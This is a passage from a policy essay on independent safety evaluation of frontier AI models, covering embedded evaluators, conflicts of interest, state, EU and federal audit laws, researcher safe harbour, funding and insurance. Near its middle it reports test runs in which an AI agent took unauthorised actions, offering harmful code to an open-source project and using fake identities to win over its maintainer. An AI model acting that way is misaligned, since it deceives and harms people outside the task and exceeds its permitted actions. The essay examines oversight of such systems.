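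Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, concludes that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of what evaluators examine. Mowshowitz is more positive, welcoming the choice of organisations and the fact that OpenAI acted without legal compulsion, but he says the programme falls short of Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI instead linked the programme to the White House Accord, the voluntary pledge that six companies had signed on 29 September. The Accord requires much less than Altman promised, so OpenAI can more easily say it has complied.

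### Secrets and security

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. An evaluator who knows how OpenAI trains its models could take a job at Anthropic the following month, or accidentally reveal the information to Anthropic. The problem is especially clear at METR, which now works with both companies. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, presumably to deal with evaluators moving to competitors.

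Evaluators might also be easier to attack than developers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. The incident supports OpenAI's practice of keeping evaluators' devices in the building, but it has little bearing on whether evaluators can interview engineers in private or report that something was redacted.

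Evaluators need secrecy as well. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer shouldn't see an evaluator's held-back test questions, because the test could then lose its value. An evaluator may find it harder to keep those questions private when she works on a developer's laptop in the developer's office. She could run the most sensitive tests from her own premises, but then the developer would have to send an unreleased model outside the building.

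In a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. This is partly true, since no government or industry body has fixed the terms for embedding, and the Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessment as a whole as relatively new. But OpenAI had unofficial models to follow. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months before OpenAI announced its programme, and Anthropic had already agreed to let METR publish without approval.

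### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Another of Anthropic's evaluators, Faculty, belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic said in September that it was working on an arrangement with Faculty that would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended.

Accenture also has a large commercial relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership with a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. Accenture earns money by helping its clients adopt products like Claude, so a damaging report from Faculty could hurt its parent company's sales.

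Faculty seems, on the published facts, to fail the Forum's requirement that an evaluator have no other significant business with the developer. The Forum doesn't define "significant", and Accenture is big enough to argue that Anthropic accounts for a small part of its revenue. Accenture also works with OpenAI, so it has less reason to favour Claude over a rival, but it still has a reason to want businesses to feel comfortable buying AI.

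Financial auditors had a similar conflict. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from consulting and other work for the energy company Enron than from auditing its accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. A comparable rule for AI would bar Faculty from judging Claude's safety while Accenture helps businesses use Claude.

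CNA reports that Anthropic's partnerships, other than the one with METR, are at an early stage and come with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty may find faults that Anthropic's engineers are glad to know about, but its approval would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role with that of the examiners regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff, and decades of established procedure. He argues that six people with access to a frontier developer's records will spend most of their time trying to keep up with the records.

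John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, is much more enthusiastic and hopes the arrangement will become standard. He and Krell largely agree on its direction. Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable, which outsiders can easily check.

The more important difference is that a bank examiner has more power. She works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't remove her. METR can publish an alarming report, but Anthropic decides what to do about it and whether METR can keep working inside the company. This also makes the Forum's condition on retaliation hard to satisfy through a voluntary contract, because a developer that dislikes an evaluator can let the agreement expire instead of suing.

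METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are usually confidential. If it finds a serious problem at Anthropic, it can tell the public without waiting for a regulator to act.

Bank supervision also shows that inspectors can become less independent when they work inside a company for a long time. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found its examiners too deferential to the banks they supervised. METR's researchers will share offices with people who have similar training and many of the same worries about AI, so they could become less independent even without pressure from Anthropic. Rotating staff would help, though each newcomer would need time to learn how Anthropic works.

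### Reports published since the announcements

Since the new access was announced, METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, one on 20 October about misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on 5 November about the risks of automating AI research. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year by then, so the reviews alone don't show how much the new access has added.

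In its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February report, METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. Anthropic's report had relied heavily on such evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models. Anthropic had requested no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave the evidence out. A report with no redactions can therefore be impossible for the public to check.

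OpenAI's new agreements will take longer to produce results. Transluce announced its six-week pilot on 13 November, so the pilot can't finish before Christmas, and Apollo's four-month agreement will run until at least mid-March 2027.

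## Laws, public institutes and funding for independent safety work

METR can stay inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. A law can make such access mandatory by specifying which developers outsiders must assess and penalising any that refuse. By December 2026, the European Union and Illinois had laws that do part of this, California had a voluntary scheme, and a stronger federal bill was pending in the US Congress.

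### Laws in Europe, Illinois and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require outsiders to do the testing. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 adds the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test a new model. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early for an evaluator and can't find one. The exception for a failed search could apply often, because so few organisations can test frontier models.

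Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer therefore can't prevent an examination by letting a contract lapse. But the Commission doesn't have to use these powers, so a developer could sell a model in Europe for years without an official examining it.

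Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the law covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, so a developer couldn't avoid the audits by leaving the state.

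The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework and whether its internal controls work. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must look for material gaps and that the public gets a summary. The audit can catch a developer breaking its promises, but it is less useful if the promises are weak. For instance, after Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, an auditor would have had no such pledge to check.

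The penalty also looks small. Before the governor signed the bill, Tech Jack Solutions reported that fines could reach $3 million per violation, though it warned that the figure needed checking against the bill's text. If the figure is right, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires much less. It concerns *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to check developers against safety requirements. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for recognising IVOs. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. If one does, the IVO may charge it market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

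Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer. At first, certification by an approved body would have been a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. A later version would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions, and under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence. SB 813 passed without the liability shield, although AI Frontiers describes the bill as having failed.

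Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. The bill creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters reports that it also bars registered auditors from retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing, and lets the state remove auditors that break the rules. California could therefore have vetted auditors before any law there requires developers to use them.

### The FRONTIER Act

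The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to have both an auditor and an IVO. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The auditor would check each year whether a developer follows its safety framework, as in Illinois. The IVO, which would need a federal licence, would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

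The bill defines a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That leaves much to the IVO's judgement. The IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass deaths, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

If an IVO reported on 1 March that a developer's test environments were poorly isolated, the developer and the Commerce Department would receive the report at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its planned response, and the IVO would have a week after that to judge whether the plan was adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send the IVO's opinion to the government and publish a redacted copy of the report. If officials thought a redaction went too far, the department could read the full version and decide whether the bill allowed the redaction.

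This is much stronger than the contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with their embedded evaluators. The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, including those related to internal deployment. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, including for internal use.

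A developer that denied access would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. In the earlier example, delaying a launch by two months cost a developer $500 million in profit. Refusing access for those two months would cost at most about $60 million per violation, so the fine alone might not deter it. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance.

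The bill is weakest on what happens after a critical report. The developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill itself doesn't require it to adopt them. Later regulations would determine when correction is compulsory, and the emergency power applies only if a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan proposed revisions on 19 November that would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast.

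The size thresholds also leave a gap for developers without revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, estimates that roughly five companies would need an IVO. It credits the bill with fixing the "Ilya loophole" in an earlier draft, under which a developer with plenty of capital but no revenue had no obligations. The fix is only partial, though. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, would have to report serious incidents once it had trained a large enough model. But even the yearly audit applies only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue over three years, however much they spend, so a company that sells nothing would still need neither an audit nor an IVO.

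Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

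### The bill's prospects and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the full House could vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session starts on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

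Obernolte and Trahan's bill originally blocked states from imposing new audit and reporting duties on developers, which could have stopped Illinois from strengthening its law. Trahan's revisions would override only weaker state laws. Democrats will control both chambers in January, but they will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto the bill.

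Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing". In September, six technology executives signed the White House Accord with him. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) stresses that it is voluntary. A company that breaks it may get bad publicity, but no regulator can fine it for doing so.

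| Rule | Who must be assessed | By whom, and how often | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories that offer the most capable models | Independent evaluators for each new model, with exceptions; the Commission whenever it chooses to use its powers | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Reportedly up to $3 million per violation |
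| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Recognised IVOs and registered auditors, if a developer hires one | None for developers that don't |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | An independent auditor, yearly | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | The yearly auditor, plus a licensed IVO that reports at least every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
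| White House Accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Internal and external auditors | None |

### Public institutes and their dependence on consent

Governments can also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are publicly funded and have staff who can work with classified information. But neither can legally require a developer to hand over a model.

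No law establishes CAISI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it inside his department, so a later secretary could presumably close it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by agreement. A June draft of the federal legislation would have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years.

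Outside researchers can get very good access when a developer consents. In September 2025 Anthropic said that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, as well as to unreleased configurations and internal security information. The researchers looked for ways around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

A year later Anthropic did not let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in the British government, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

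Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations because the model can do sensitive cybersecurity and biology research that others could misuse. The company said it was working to widen access. The restriction doesn't explain why the institute was left out, since Anthropic had restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, in a similar way and the institute still tested it. Ticong found no public explanation for the difference.

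A few weeks earlier, the institute's tests of Mythos 5 and other models had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent offered harmful code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to try to win over its maintainer. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic accepted that security controls and the model's behaviour had both failed, and paused some external cyber evaluations.

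The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted to avoid another embarrassing report or to improve containment before letting anyone repeat such tests. In Anthropic's own simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The public institute that had seen the problem in practice couldn't check this improvement before the release.

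A legal power of access would help, but its wording would matter. A British law that covered only models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering there. It might have applied to Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model, but Fable blocks much of the work the institute would want to test.

### Protection for independent researchers

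Most researchers who study AI models don't work for a public institute or a contracted evaluator. They use ordinary accounts, whose terms may forbid what they need to do. A researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it to, and the developer's software may then close her account.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly, or suspend their accounts. Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. To stop developers from admitting only friendly researchers, a university or another third party could vet applicants, or researchers could appeal suspensions through a fair process.

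Developers have adopted parts of this. Signatories of the EU's Code promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators don't disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. Several developers pay people who find ways around their safeguards, but often on restrictive terms. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a method that would defeat the biology safeguards of ChatGPT's agent, but it chose who could take part and made them sign a non-disclosure agreement, which could help it fix a flaw without telling anyone else that the flaw existed.

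American law gives independent safety researchers little help. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting them from the rules against bypassing digital locks. It concluded that their problems came mostly from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption wouldn't change.

These protections work much better for people who study a developer's model than for people who study a deployed product. OpenAI could promise not to sue a researcher who tests its models, but that promise wouldn't bind a furniture shop whose assistant runs on one of them. If the researcher posed as a customer and asked 500 questions about refunds, the shop could block her or sue her for breaking its terms. She probably wouldn't be committing a crime in the United States. In 2020 a federal judge concluded that researchers who open false accounts on job sites to test for discrimination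 don't break the main hacking law merely by violating the sites' terms.

Even with permission to ask questions, the researcher couldn't see how often real customers received a false answer. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial model. A national authority vets researchers who want internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, and the company must provide it. But this requirement applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which excludes nearly every shop and hospital. A comparable rule for AI could require developers to let vetted researchers search conversations from many deployers at once, with customers' details removed. The deployers would have to agree or be required by law to take part, because many of the conversations also contain their business secrets.

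### Ways of paying evaluators

Someone has to pay the auditors, the IVOs and the independent researchers, and the source of the money affects who can dismiss them.

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer, though a law can make it hire a replacement |
| Donors | Donors choose whom to fund, and developers choose whom to admit | Donors can stop giving, and a developer can withdraw access |
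| A levy on developers | A regulator or an independent committee | The regulator or committee |
| The state | Ministers or officials | Ministers can cut the budget, and a developer can refuse access unless the law requires it |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer, or a developer that moves to another insurer |

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the auditor, and both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act rely on it. Even if payment can't depend on the result, the auditor still has a reason to please the developer, because it hopes to be hired again next year.

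Donations let an evaluator refuse developers' money, as METR does. In 2024 METR announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors to support non-profits. That is a lot for a small research organisation, but only 3.4% of the yearly revenue at which Illinois starts to require audits. Donors can also have ties to developers. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. An evaluator that relied on one such donor should disclose it, although the investment doesn't mean that Tallinn protects Anthropic.

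A levy could raise more. If developers paid 0.1% of their revenue, a company with $20 billion a year would contribute $20 million, more than METR's whole grant. The company would have to pay even if it objected to the last report, and a regulator could assign the evaluator at random, as in the Gujarat trial. Illinois has adopted only part of this idea. Large developers there pay assessments that help fund the law's administration, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), but each still hires its own auditor.

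Funding from general taxation is free of developers' influence but still subject to political pressure. A government that regards AI as essential to its economy may prefer an institute that reassures people. The best protection is probably a mix of funding sources, so that an evaluator that loses a grant or contract can keep working while it finds another.

### The case for licensed verifiers

Supporters of IVOs think governments aren't well placed to write detailed safety rules for frontier AI, because officials understand the models less well than developers do and a rule can be out of date before it takes effect. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets" instead. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private organisations that compete to find good ways of checking whether those outcomes are met. Developers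 would have to pay one of these organisations for oversight.

The idea has spread quickly. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer. Its head of US policy, Nat Purser, called the FRONTIER Act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, though she wanted improvements.

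In the AI Frontiers article, the Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVO, so IVOs would compete for developers' business. This competition is supposed to improve the checks, but unless someone can tell a careful assessment from a careless one, the easiest way for an IVO to win business is to be quick, cheap and undemanding.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this objection. The Commerce Department could refuse a licence to an organisation too close to the industry, and could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. The department would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that approved a model with inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. These powers could work well if officials ordered extra assessments often. If they waited for disasters to expose bad IVOs, a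 lenient one could stay in business for years, because most unsafe models won't cause a catastrophe in any given year.

The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without this protection, few organisations would apply for a licence, because a non-profit with $17 million couldn't risk a claim for $1 billion. But the protection would also cover an IVO that was merely careless.

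### Compulsory insurance

The institute's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer would still want the developer's business, but it would have to pay for the damage if it underestimated the danger. It would therefore have a reason to hire demanding evaluators and charge more for a risky model.

Insurance could also correct the release decision in the earlier example, where the developer shipped because waiting would cost it $500 million in profit and save it only $200 million in expected losses. If the law required it to carry $50 billion of insurance, a fair premium for the 1% chance of an accident would be $500 million. Waiting would then save it $700 million in premium and expected losses, so the developer would wait.

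This works only if the insurer estimates the risk correctly. If it thought the chance of an accident was 0.3%, the premium would be $150 million, waiting would save $350 million, and the developer would ship. Insurers usually estimate risks from past claims, as they do for car accidents, but there is no record of catastrophic accidents caused by AI. An insurer would have to rely on the same uncertain tests as everyone else, though it would have more reason to question them.

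Insurers may be unwilling to sell $50 billion of cover. American nuclear plants, which have a much longer safety record than AI, carry about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all the reactor operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Federal law limits their liability beyond that. AI could be harder to insure than reactors, because a fault in one model might cause losses at thousands of deployers on the same day.

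An insurer also pays only when its customer is legally responsible. If injured people can't prove that a model caused their loss, or if the courts blame the deployer, the developer's premium will be too low however well the insurer understands the model. Insurance gives no protection against a disaster so large that neither the insurer nor the courts could function afterwards. Insurers would be most useful for harms that are serious but small enough to cover, such as fraud, data theft and damage to other companies' systems. For the rarest and largest risks, a government would still need evaluators it chooses itself and the power to stop a model before it causes harm.
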